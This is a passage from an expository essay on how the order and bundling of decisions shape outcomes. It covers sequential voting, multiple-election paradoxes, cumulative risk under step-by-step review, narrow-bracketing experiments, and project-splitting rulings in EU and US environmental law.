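With ten issues there are 1,024 possible outcomes, but the winner has to beat only ten of them. Since it wins each contest by a majority, at least one voter must rank it above six or more of those ten, and therefore seventh from the bottom or higher. Xia and colleagues prove that no higher rank can be guaranteed. With 201 or more voters, there are preferences under which no voter ranks the winner higher than seventh from the bottom, and every voter prefers the same 969 outcomes to it.

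Choosing the order at random does not prevent bad outcomes, because the same bad outcome can win in every order. For ten issues and at least 2,048 voters, Xia and colleagues construct preferences for which one outcome wins in every order even though every voter ranks it among their worst 12.

The table shows how much the worst case improves when preferences have more structure. It gives the winner's position, counting up from the worst of the 1,024 outcomes, in the ranking of the voter who likes it most.

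| What voters' preferences are like | Honest voting | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any preferences | Not defined | 7th |
| The best choice on an issue may depend on earlier decisions, but not later ones | Between 32nd and 64th | Between 7th and 10th |
| Separable: the best choice on an issue never depends on the others | Between 32nd and 64th | Between 32nd and 64th |
| Earlier issues always matter more than later ones | 769th | 769th |

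Looking ahead makes the worst case much worse in the second row and no better in any other. These results show that such preferences exist, but not how often they occur. Xia and colleagues leave open which outcomes can win under some order when voters look ahead, so this model has no known equivalent of the Condorcet set.

*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz, 1987) argues that strategic voting protects voters from an agenda setter less than earlier research suggested. That research found that the setter has almost dictatorial influence over honest voters and considerably less over strategic ones, but it considered only *amendment agendas*, in which two options face each other, the winner meets a third, and so on. Many real agendas in Congress have other forms, and when these are included, the setter has more influence, even over strategic voters.

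An agenda setter who can write new proposals after each vote has even more power. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that such a setter gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting policy. The voters in their model look ahead, and the setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds when the range of possible policies is rich enough, such as when the legislature is dividing money. An earlier version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), also states that the setter can gain by tying a narrow question to other issues, even ones already settled the way the setter wants.

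### Does strategic voting make the order matter more?

Lehtinen (2014), in *Strategic Voting and the Degree of Path-Dependence*, used computer simulations to study how far the order of votes can move the result. The simulated voters chose between rival options under amendment agendas. They had only rough information about each other's preferences and voted for whichever side offered the higher expected value. Each set-up had 201 voters and 1,000 elections.

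Lehtinen measures path dependence by squaring the share of orders in which each option wins and subtracting the sum of these squares from one. The score is zero if the same option wins in every order. With four options, the maximum is 0.75, when each wins in a quarter of the orders.

On average, strategic voting raised the score, mainly because many elections have a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in a two-way vote. With six options, 69.9% of the simulated elections had one. Honest voters choose the Condorcet winner in every order, but strategic voters may not.

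In one of Lehtinen's examples, two voters value option B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0. A third values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0. B is the Condorcet winner. Suppose A faces B first, and the winner faces C. All three believe A would have a 90% chance of beating C, and B only 70%. For the first two voters, backing A has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while backing B has an expected value of 0.7. They therefore vote for A, which goes on to win, whereas B would win if it entered last.

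This qualifies the rule that consistent majorities make the order irrelevant, because that rule assumes honest votes. When there was no Condorcet winner, strategic voting lowered the score instead, because voters concentrated on the option with the highest total value. It also made that option win more often overall. In these simulations, strategic voting made results depend more on the order but also made them better on average, whereas Xia and colleagues show how bad the worst case can be. Lehtinen's options compete for a single choice, so the size of the effect may not carry over to linked proposals.

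### What the manipulator needs to know

To get a target result from honest voters, an agenda setter needs to know the majority's verdict on each issue and how the issues constrain one another, but not who holds which view. If the target is in the Condorcet set, the setter can reach it by putting first the issues on which the target agrees with the majority. For a short agenda, an informal poll would be enough to learn the majority's verdicts.

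Long agendas may be harder to manipulate through the order of votes. Conitzer, Lang and Xia show that when a group votes on related issues in sequence, finding a favourable order is computationally hard in most cases. Such results describe how quickly the work grows as issues are added, so they offer little protection on a short agenda. Four proposals have only 24 possible orders, all of which a computer can easily check.

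The problem is easier when only one of the options can be chosen. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) gives fast methods for finding a favourable agenda, if one exists, when voters are honest. They cover both amendment agendas and the *successive procedure*, in which the group votes on accepting each option in turn and stops when one passes. The successive procedure gives the setter more scope to choose the winner. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) notes that any option that can win under some amendment agenda can also win under some successive one. But in tests on real preference data, the setter usually had no agenda that would work. If the setter knows only part of the voters' preferences, even working out whether an option could win becomes computationally hard under both procedures.

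If voters look ahead, the setter also has to predict how they will reason. Ali and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone's preferences. Xia and colleagues assume the same and consider it the most significant assumption in their model.

A voter who misreports needs less information but takes a risk. By March, member 3 has seen the votes on taxes and education, but still needs to know that the other two members are split on health and that member 2 will support defence in April. If member 2 opposes it, member 3 has given up the health increase for nothing.

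## Can every step pass although the whole plan would fail?

A group can approve every step of a plan by a large majority and still vote down the plan itself, and a single reviewer can approve a series of steps that they would refuse as a package. The steps need not contradict one another, as the majority findings do in a discursive dilemma, because steps that are possible together can still add up to something nobody wants. Step-by-step review can also reject a plan that whole-plan review would accept.

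### Different people object to different steps

Suppose ten people vote on a plan with three steps. Two of them object to the first step, another two to the second, and another two to the third. If they vote on each step separately, every step passes eight to two. But six of the ten object to at least one step, so the whole plan loses six to four if people vote for it only when they accept every step.

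The same count gives a general bound. If a share q of the voters supports each of k steps, a share 1 − q objects to each one. The share who object to at least one step is therefore at most k(1 − q), and everyone else accepts the whole plan:

support for the whole plan ≥ 1 − k(1 − q).

The plan is guaranteed a majority only when the right-hand side exceeds one half, which means q must exceed 1 − 1/(2k). The table's last column gives this threshold. The other columns assume that each step has 80% support.

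| Steps | Support for the plan, worst case | If objections are independent | If the same people object each time | Support per step that guarantees the plan a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% | over 75% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | 80% | over 83.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 33% | 80% | over 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% | 80% | over 95% |

How far support falls depends on how much the objectors to different steps overlap. If largely the same people object to every step, the plan is about as popular as its least popular step.

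In a three-step plan, each step needs the support of more than five sixths of the voters to guarantee the whole plan a majority. Dietrich and List's condition for ruling out contradictory verdicts requires only more than two thirds.

### A result that nobody voted for

In the extreme case, no voter supports the full set of results. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker named this possibility in *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998). It can happen with only three voters. If their ballots on three proposals are YYN, YNY and NYY (Y for yes, N for no), every proposal passes by two votes to one, but nobody voted for all three. Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) links this paradox to logical contradictions like the one in the government's budget, where the three members voted in the same pattern on the spending increases.

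With only two proposals, the winning combination of votes cannot be the least popular. If both proposals pass, for example, more people must have voted yes on both than no on both. But the winning combination can come third out of four. Brams and colleagues found a case in the US House of Representatives in 1993, when members passed President Clinton's budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in November. Only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% supported only NAFTA, 32% only the budget and 14% neither. No Republican voted for the budget, and most Democrats opposed NAFTA.

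They also examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in November 1990, when California voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Not one ballot matched the county's results on all 28, which is unsurprising given more than 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence. The county approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters chose. It was the fifth most common of the eight possible combinations, behind approving all three (26%) and rejecting all three (25%).

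We cannot tell from ballots like these whether the whole package would have failed. A member of Congress who voted only for NAFTA might still have preferred both bills to neither. To find out, we would need to know how many unwelcome steps a voter will tolerate to get the rest.

### Voters who tolerate some steps they dislike

Every step of a plan can win a majority although the whole plan would fail, even if voters accept any plan when they support more than half of its steps. This is called *Anscombe's paradox*, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who described it in 1976. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three proposals. Two voters support all three proposals, and the other three voters each support only one, a different one in each case. Every proposal passes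 by three votes to two, but a plan combining them loses by three votes to two because three voters oppose most of it.

The paradox is easier to prevent when voters are more tolerant and reject the plan only if they object to more than half of its steps. Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that it cannot occur among such voters if support for the steps averages at least three quarters. In a group with no ties or abstentions, the plan loses only if more than half of the voters each object to more than half of the steps, which takes more than a quarter of all possible objections. Unlike the earlier bound, this requirement does not depend on the number of steps. With ten steps, average support of 75% keeps the plan from losing, but if voters insist on liking every step, each step needs 95% support to guarantee the same result. Baharav and colleagues extend Wagner's rule to voters who care more about some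 issues than others.

Enough agreement among the voters also prevents the paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) reports a result by Laffond and Lainé that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41.4% of the issues.

Without such conditions, the two verdicts can differ greatly. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, construct a case in which seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine proposals, although seven of the nine have majority support. Each voter likes only four proposals, but that makes 28 votes in favour, enough to give seven proposals the four votes each needs for a majority.

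The verdict on the package is not obviously the better one. If the group votes separately, it passes the seven popular proposals and drops the two that everyone opposes, which matches 42 of the 63 individual opinions (seven voters on nine proposals). Rejecting the package matches only 35. In the five-voter example, passing everything matches nine of the fifteen opinions, and rejecting everything matches six. If the proposals do not affect one another and all matter equally, separate majority votes always match the most opinions. In a package vote, each voter decides by whether they come out ahead overall, so a narrow loss counts as much as a heavy one.

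Splitting a plan into packages rather than single steps can also reverse the result. Jones and colleagues imagine seven friends sharing a pizza. Three like meat toppings but not vegetables, three like vegetables but not meat, and one likes everything. A pizza with all the toppings loses by six votes to one. If the friends vote on meat and vegetables separately, each passes by four votes to three, and the group gets the pizza it would reject in a single vote.

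When Jones and colleagues randomly generated opinions and randomly divided each package in two, both halves went the opposite way from the whole in 3.3% to 8.6% of cases, depending on the number of voters and issues. Deliberate division is far more effective at reversing decisions. They drew 1,000 simulated committees of 31 people from a 2020 survey of American voters, using answers to 11 policy questions. For every committee, they found a set of packages that decided most of the 11 issues against the majority, usually seven or eight and in one committee ten. The search used complete knowledge of every member's opinions and treated all issues as equally important to everyone, so these figures show what a very well-informed agenda setter could do.

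### When one step changes the value of another

The voters so far have had *separable* preferences, meaning they could judge each step without knowing what would happen to the others. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge, 2018) gives an example of non-separable preferences, in which a voter supports a property tax increase only if a proposal to improve the roads also passes. The voter cannot express that condition on a ballot that lists each proposal separately.

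Such preferences can lead to worse results than spread-out objections do. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) gives an example in which three voters' favourite outcomes are YYN, YNY and NYY, and all three rank YYY last. If they vote for their favourites, every proposal passes by two to one and everyone gets their worst outcome. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* tells a story that fits these votes. Three roommates like the idea of buying a grill, a football table and faster internet, but each privately believes they cannot afford all three. They vote on the purchases at the same time, and all three pass.

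This could not happen with separable preferences. A voter who ranked YYY last would prefer "no" on every proposal and vote that way, so if everyone ranked it last, every proposal would fail unanimously. A group with separable preferences may still dislike the whole package it passes, as the five voters showed.

The example also depends on how people vote when they don't know the other results. *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, by Xia, Lang and Ying, illustrates this with a town of five voters deciding whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court.

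| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | Pool only | Court only | Neither | Both |
| Voters 3 and 4 | Court only | Pool only | Neither | Both |
| Voter 5 | Both | Pool only | Court only | Neither |

If everyone votes for their first choice, the pool and the court each pass by three votes to two, and the town builds both. Yet four of the five voters would choose neither over both. Xia, Lang and Ying call such voting "optimistic", because voters 1 and 2 support the pool on the assumption that the court will fail. They consider this assumption arbitrary, although experiments give it some support. Lang and Xia (2009) point out that only voter 5 can vote on both facilities without risk of regret.

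If the town votes on one project at a time and announces each result before the next vote, it avoids the outcome that most people hate, but its choice then depends on the order of the votes. If the pool comes first, it passes, and voters 1 to 4 then oppose the court, which fails by four votes to one. If the court comes first, the town builds the court and rejects the pool.

In *A Problem with Referendums*, Lacy and Niou show that sequential voting never produces an outcome that everyone ranks last, or one that would lose a two-way vote against every other outcome, because the winner must beat at least one alternative in the last vote. They also argue that legislatures are better placed than referendums to avoid such outcomes, because legislatures can more easily vote in sequence and trade votes.

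Beating one alternative is a weak test, however. The smallest version of an example by Xia, Lang and Ying has three voters and three proposals, A, B and C. Each voter's first choice is a different pair of proposals, and everyone's second choice is to do nothing.

| | First choice | Second choice | Rank of "all three pass", out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A and B | Nothing | 8th |
| Voter 2 | A and C | Nothing | 7th |
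| Voter 3 | B and C | Nothing | 5th |

Voters 1 and 2 pass A, each hoping for their favourite pair. Voter 3 wanted B and C without A, but now that A has passed, this voter's best remaining outcome is all three. Voters 1 and 3 therefore pass B. Voter 2 can no longer get A and C alone, and prefers all three to just A and B, so voters 2 and 3 pass C. Every vote is two to one, and each voter knows all the earlier results. Yet all three voters prefer each of the four outcomes in which A fails, including doing nothing, to passing all three.

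The problem arises in the first vote, when people have to judge A without knowing what will follow. Xia, Lang and Ying therefore look for an order in which each voter's preference on an issue depends only on the issues that come before it. If such an order exists, sequential majority voting chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The town has no such order, because the values of the pool and the court depend on each other. Foresight does not reliably solve the problem either, as Xia, Conitzer and Lang showed with ten-issue examples.

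The alternative is to vote on complete plans. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, note that this avoids the paradoxes of voting feature by feature but find it computationally demanding. Even ten yes-or-no steps make too many plans for people to rank. If voters instead describe their preferences in a compact form, such as "white wine if we have fish", even working out whether a majority prefers one plan to another is computationally hard in general. Xia, Conitzer and Lang show that even when voters honestly rank complete outcomes, some common voting rules can choose one near the bottom of every ranking. The Borda count, which gives each outcome points according to its position in each ranking, is among the rules that cannot.

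### Small risks that add up

Every step of an unacceptable plan can pass even without disagreement between voters. A single reviewer can approve them all if the reviewer's standard applies to each step but not to the total.

Suppose a reviewer rejects any step with more than a 2% chance of causing serious harm. A plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 1% chance, so every step passes. The chance that none of them causes serious harm is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The whole plan therefore has about an 18% chance of causing serious harm, nine times the limit for one step.

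The example does not require the steps to be independent. If no two steps could cause harm on the same occasion, the total risk would be 20%, the highest possible. It would be much lower only if the same events caused many steps to fail together. At the extreme, where one hidden fault would make all twenty fail at once, the total risk is 1%.

To keep the whole plan under 2%, the reviewer could lower the limit for each of the twenty steps to about 0.1%, or keep a running total and stop before it reaches 2%. With a running total, the first two steps reviewed would pass, with a combined risk of 1.99%, and the other eighteen would fail, so whether a step passes would depend on its place in the order.

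The plan can still be worth approving despite its 18% risk, because twenty useful steps bring more benefit than one and a reviewer may reasonably accept more risk in return. If each step's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and both add up across steps, the plan is worth carrying out. The step-by-step and whole-plan verdicts conflict when the reviewer also limits the plan's total risk, which makes most sense if the harm would be irreversible. A per-step limit cannot enforce a limit on the total, because total risk also depends on the number of steps. Someone who can divide an action with an 18% risk into twenty parts with a 1% risk each can get all of it approved.

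### One reviewer and two steps that clash

Even without risk limits, a reviewer who cares only about the value of the result can make a mistake by judging steps separately. Suppose a doctor is considering two medicines, A and B. Compared with no treatment, each is worth 2 to the patient if taken alone, but they interact badly, so taking both is worth −3.

The doctor can judge each medicine *in isolation*, by comparing it with no treatment, or *incrementally*, by asking what it adds to the medicines the patient already takes.

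| Method | First decision | Second decision | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In isolation, either order | Accept (+2) | Accept (+2) | −3 |
| Incrementally, A first | Accept A (+2) | Reject B (−5) | 2 |
| Incrementally, B first | Accept B (+2) | Reject A (−5) | 2 |
| Yes-or-no vote on the package | Reject both (−3) | None | 0 |

The figure of −5 is the difference between taking both medicines (−3) and taking one (2). Isolated judgment gives the same verdicts in every order, but it approves both medicines even though they are harmful together. Incremental judgment avoids this by taking the first medicine into account when judging the second, so the order determines which one is approved. A yes-or-no verdict on the package also avoids the harmful combination, but it rejects both medicines and loses the benefit of taking one. A doctor who compared all four possible treatments (neither,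 A, B or both) would choose either A or B, which are equally good.

Incremental judgment comes with a guarantee. Write v(S) for the value of a set of accepted steps S, let S₀ be the starting point, with nothing accepted, and let Sₜ be the set after decision t. The total change in value is the sum of the changes at each decision:

v(Sₖ) − v(S₀) = [v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₖ) − v(Sₖ₋₁)].

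Each accepted step adds a positive term to the sum, because the reviewer accepts only improvements, and each rejected step adds zero, because the set stays the same. The sum therefore cannot be negative, so a reviewer who judges every increment correctly never ends up below the starting point, however many steps there are and however they interact.

A result can satisfy the guarantee and still be far worse than the best one available. Suppose A is worth 100 alone, B is worth 1 alone, and the two together are worth nothing. If A comes first, the reviewer accepts it, rejects B and ends with 100. If B comes first, the reviewer accepts it, then has to reject A because adding it would reduce the value from 1 to 0. Someone who controls the order can exploit this by first proposing a small, harmless step that blocks a much better one.

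The guarantee also requires the reviewer to know what they have already accepted and to measure every step on the same scale. A group that decides by majority has no such scale. For example, three towns might vote on three projects, each worth 1 to two of the towns and −3 to the third, with a different town losing each time. Every project passes by two votes to one, even if the towns judge each project's added value perfectly. Each town gains 1 twice and loses 3 once, so all three end up worse off by 1 and would reject the projects as a package. The order of the votes makes no difference here, because no project affects the value of another.

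### Good plans that fail one step at a time

A step can also look worse alone than it does as part of a plan. Suppose the first step is digging the foundations of a house and the second is building the house. Foundations alone are worth −1, because they cost money and leave a hole in the ground. A house without foundations is also worth −1. Together they are worth 4. A reviewer who judges each step in isolation rejects both, and so does one who judges incrementally, whichever step is reviewed first. Only a reviewer who judges the whole plan accepts it.

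If B had some value without A, say 1, the result would depend on which action the reviewer considered first. A reviewer who considers B first accepts it, then accepts A because it raises the total value from 1 to 4. A reviewer who considers A first rejects it, then accepts B and ends with 1, unless someone proposes A again.

Groups can fail in the same way. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* describes a college with too few parking spaces. Its students vote on whether to double the permit price and whether to build a garage.

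| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | Price rise only | Garage only | Both | Neither |
| Mike | Garage only | Both | Price rise only | Neither |
| Pete | Neither | Garage only | Price rise only | Both |

If they vote simultaneously for their first choices, the price rise gets only Dave's vote and the garage only Mike's. Both fail by two votes to one, so the college does nothing, which Dave and Mike consider the worst outcome. As a package, the two proposals would pass by two votes to one, because Dave and Mike both prefer them to doing nothing. If they vote on one proposal at a time, the second passes after the first fails. Dave joins Mike in supporting the garage once the price rise has failed, and Mike joins Dave in supporting the price rise if the garage fails first.

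The town with the pool and the tennis court could also fail this way if its voters were pessimistic. Suppose that when voters 1 to 4 vote on each facility, they assume the other will pass. Since they would rather have one than both, they vote against each. Both then fail by four votes to one, although all five voters prefer either facility to neither.

The error to expect from a single reviewer depends on how the steps affect each other's value. If each step becomes less valuable as others are accepted, as with the two medicines, a reviewer who judges each step alone will accept too many. A step that is harmful alone can never become worthwhile in this case, so no good plan can consist entirely of such steps. If each step becomes more valuable as others are added, as with the house, steps that are worthwhile alone are also worthwhile together, but the reviewer may reject steps that later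 ones would have made worthwhile. Many real plans contain both kinds of link, and a reviewer who sees only the current step cannot tell them apart.

A reviewer who approves the foundations for the sake of the house gives up the protection of judging each step on its own. If the builder goes bankrupt after laying the foundations, the reviewer is left with no house and a loss of 1.

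## Do people and institutions approve more when a project comes in pieces?

Sometimes they do, but not as a general rule. A legislature that votes on a budget item by item may spend more or less than one that sets the total first. People often judge linked choices separately, and this changes what they choose but doesn't always make them approve more. The best-known experiment on whether reviewers let gradual changes through failed to replicate. Courts and legislatures still treat splitting and bundling as ways to get around a reviewer, and have rules against both.

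### Fixing the total before the items

In *Reconciliation and the Size of the Budget*, Ferejohn and Krehbiel (1987) showed that a legislature does not necessarily spend less if it fixes the total first and then divides it up. They compared that procedure with piecemeal budgeting, in which the total is the sum of the separate items.

A small example shows why either procedure can produce the larger budget. Three members have these ideal budgets:

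| | Education | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Member 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Member 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Suppose each member judges a budget by its straight-line distance from their ideal, so that the median position wins each vote. If they vote on education and then defence, they spend 3 on each, for a total of 6. If they vote on the total first, they spend 10 instead of 6, because members 1 and 2 both want a total of 10. They then divide it equally, because one of those two members favours education, the other favours defence, and member 3 wants an even split.

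If member 3's ideal is instead 7 for each item, voting item by item produces a budget of 14, while voting on the total first still produces 10, so the same reform now cuts spending. In general, voting item by item yields the sum of the medians and voting on the total first yields the median of the totals, and either can be larger.

Any two of the three amounts determine the third, so the group cannot adopt all three medians in the table. The item medians are 3 and 3, which add up to 6, but the median total is 10. The order of decisions decides whether the group adopts the median total or the median amount for each item.

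*Budget Processes* (Ehrhart, Gardner, von Hagen and Keser, 2007) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. Groups voted on budgets either by setting the total first or by deciding item by item, and the results strongly supported the theory for both groups and individual participants. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when people have preferences of this kind, but the experiment cannot show which preferences are common in real legislatures.

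Records of real budgets are harder to interpret, because legislators can choose the procedure. Ferejohn and Krehbiel predicted that members of Congress would foresee the result of each procedure and choose the procedure whose result they preferred, and evidence from the House of Representatives for 1980–83 was generally consistent with this. If legislators do choose this way, a legislature that already wants to cut spending is more likely to adopt a procedure it expects to have that effect. A smaller budget under total-first voting may then result from the wish to cut rather than from the order of the votes.

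### Two gambles on one sheet of paper

For individuals, the best evidence concerns *narrow bracketing*, which means making each choice without full regard to the others. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated and extended an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman had published in 1981. Participants faced two decisions and knew that both would count towards their payment:

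- Choose between A, a sure gain of £2.40, and B, a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- Choose between C, a sure loss of £7.50, and D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people prefer the safe option when they stand to gain and the gamble when they stand to lose, so they choose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better in either case. This makes A and D a *dominated* pair, which nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose.

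Rabin and Weizsäcker showed other participants the same choices as a single decision among the four combinations, with the amounts added up. Almost none of them chose the dominated pair.

| | Chose A and D when the decisions were separate | Chose A and D from the four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in London, small real stakes | 28% of 53 people | 0% of 45 people |
| US survey, large hypothetical stakes | 66% of 88 people | 6% of 86 people |

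This difference came from whether someone had done the addition for participants, not from the order of the decisions. Participants saw both decisions before making either, and the first choice didn't limit the second. Spreading the decisions out also didn't make the mistake more common. In another pair of gambles from the survey, 53% chose the dominated pair when both decisions appeared on one screen, and 44% did so when other tasks came between them.

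In that second pair, 29% of people across the survey still chose the dominated combination when they saw all four combinations. Narrow bracketing cannot explain this, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for it.

The original pair works because D is the same gamble as B with £10 taken off each outcome. B is worth £2.50 on average, so someone who chooses A gives up 10p to avoid the gamble. D loses £7.50 on average, so someone who chooses D turns down a chance to avoid the same gamble without paying anything. Reversing both choices leaves the person with the same risk and 10p more.

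Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that the trick works much more generally. Suppose a person would pay one amount to avoid a gamble, and a different amount to avoid the same gamble with a fixed sum added to every outcome. If the person judges each choice separately, someone can design two choices that together cost them nearly the whole difference between those amounts. Only people whose caution never varies with the sums at stake are safe. The gambles need not be linked for the proof to hold, so it can be worth judging even independent steps together.

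Later experiments support the main finding but suggest that people vary more than Rabin and Weizsäcker's model assumed. They estimated that people made 89% of their decisions narrowly, using a model in which everyone has the same attitude to risk and brackets either narrowly or broadly. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) tested each participant's choices individually in three experiments. Between 40% and 43% of people made choices consistent with narrow but not broad bracketing, and at most 15% made choices consistent with broad but not narrow bracketing. Around half fell into neither group.

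*Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (2021) found the same kind of error outside gambling. In a preregistered experiment, two groups of online workers faced choices that led to the same total work and pay but were described differently. The description changed average willingness to work by 13% to 28%, although workers needed only very simple addition to see that the totals were the same.

None of this implies that people approve more when a plan arrives in pieces. In the London experiment, people who chose A and D refused one risk and accepted another. Seeing the choices separately led them to take the wrong risk, but not to take more risks. The participants were also deciding about their own money and work, so the results apply only indirectly to a reviewer who checks somebody else's plan.

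### Do reviewers overlook gradual change?

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested reviewers more directly. In their first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. Below each photograph was an estimate of the amount in the jar. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

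For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same estimates for six rounds. The people who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these, compared with 24% in the other group. In a second study, with 74 people, the approval rates over the first two rounds at $14 were 43% and 12%.

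The gradual rise seemed to affect what people believed as well as what they approved. In the second study, participants then made their own estimates and earned money for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a sudden one. Both figures are far below $14, so many people had probably approved estimates they did not believe. They had some financial reason to do so. Each approval earned them 4% of the estimate, and they had a one-in-ten chance of being checked and losing $5 if the estimate was too far off. Approving $14 therefore earned them 56 cents, against an average penalty of 50 cents.

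These results no longer reliably support the effect. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, Max Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original result. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

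Failed replications are common in this field. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that about half of the attempts to replicate claims from 164 papers succeeded. But when the only direct test of a surprising effect fails and an author withdraws support, little evidence for the effect remains.

Research on people's own misconduct does not fill the gap, because its results conflict and because someone who cheats gradually faces a different task from a reviewer who has to notice it. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) argues that small transgressions make larger ones more likely. But in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs reports on four later experiments in which people were more likely to become corrupt suddenly than gradually.

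The study tested whether a reviewer's history changes their standards, so even a successful replication would not have shown path dependence. Approving a $13 estimate did not commit anyone to approving $14, and the two groups saw different estimates in the first ten rounds rather than the same ones in a different order.

### Thirty small forests

Environmental law addresses the splitting of projects because many of its duties apply only above a threshold. A developer can avoid an assessment by proposing several small projects instead of one large one, and several developers can produce the same result without intending to.

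The leading European ruling is *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A 1985 directive required member states to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. For many kinds of project, it let each country set its own thresholds for assessment. Ireland required an assessment of new forestry only if the planted area exceeded 70 hectares.

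The Irish rule already blocked the simplest kind of splitting by counting any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years. The European Commission, which brought the case, objected that different developers could each stay within the limit. It pointed to Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog of about 2,097 hectares, where each tree-planting project had stayed within the limit. Thirty applicants planting 70 hectares each could have covered the whole plateau without any assessment.

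The Court ruled against Ireland. The Commission did not have to show that damage had already occurred. A country that judges projects only by size must ensure that developers cannot defeat the directive's purpose by splitting them. It may exempt a whole class of projects in advance only if the exempted projects, viewed together, are unlikely to have significant effects. This test covers accidental accumulation as well as deliberate evasion because it depends on the projects' combined effect.

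The Court applied the same reasoning to a railway in 2004. Spain had not assessed a section of about 13 kilometres on the line between Valencia and Tarragona, and argued that such a short section was not a long-distance railway. The Court replied that, under that argument, a country could escape the directive by building any long line in short sections.

The rule stayed in place when the 1985 directive was replaced. Under the current directive, adopted in 2011 and amended in 2014, authorities deciding whether a smaller project needs an assessment must consider how its effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a compilation of EU court rulings, has a section on project splitting and cumulative effects.

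### Connected actions in the United States

In American law, the main test has been how closely the pieces depend on one another. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. Under regulations adopted in 1978, agencies had to cover *connected actions* in the same study. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another that might need its own study, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. Lawyers call wrongly dividing such actions among separate reviews *segmentation*.

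In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court applied these tests to a forest road. The US Forest Service had studied the road separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. The court held that the two belonged in one study, because the timber could not be taken out without the road and there was no reason to build the road except to reach the timber.

Two changes in 2025 weakened this protection. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, including the definition of connected actions, effective 11 April. Agencies now rely on the statute, earlier court rulings and their own procedures. The duty to consider related proposals together also rests on *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency must do so when several pending proposals will have a combined effect on a region.

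The second change came on 29 May 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway into the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area of Utah. An appeals court overturned the approval because the board had not looked closely enough at the oil drilling the railway would encourage at one end and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that courts must give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases and that the board did not have to consider the effects of drilling and refining projects "separate in time or place" from the railway.

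SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports an 8–0 vote, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) notes that the justices split 5–3 over the reasons. Lawyers also disagree about how much the ruling changed. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, argue that it ended an era of environmental law where NEPA is concerned. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* finds that it adds little that is new.

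The ruling does not directly approve segmentation, because the drilling and refining were separate projects, not parts of the railway that the board had set aside for later. But a developer who builds in phases also separates the work in time, and may now argue that each phase is a separate project. Courts that defer to agencies are less likely to overrule an agency that accepts this argument. The European test is harder to avoid this way because it covers the combined effect of small projects, even unrelated ones.

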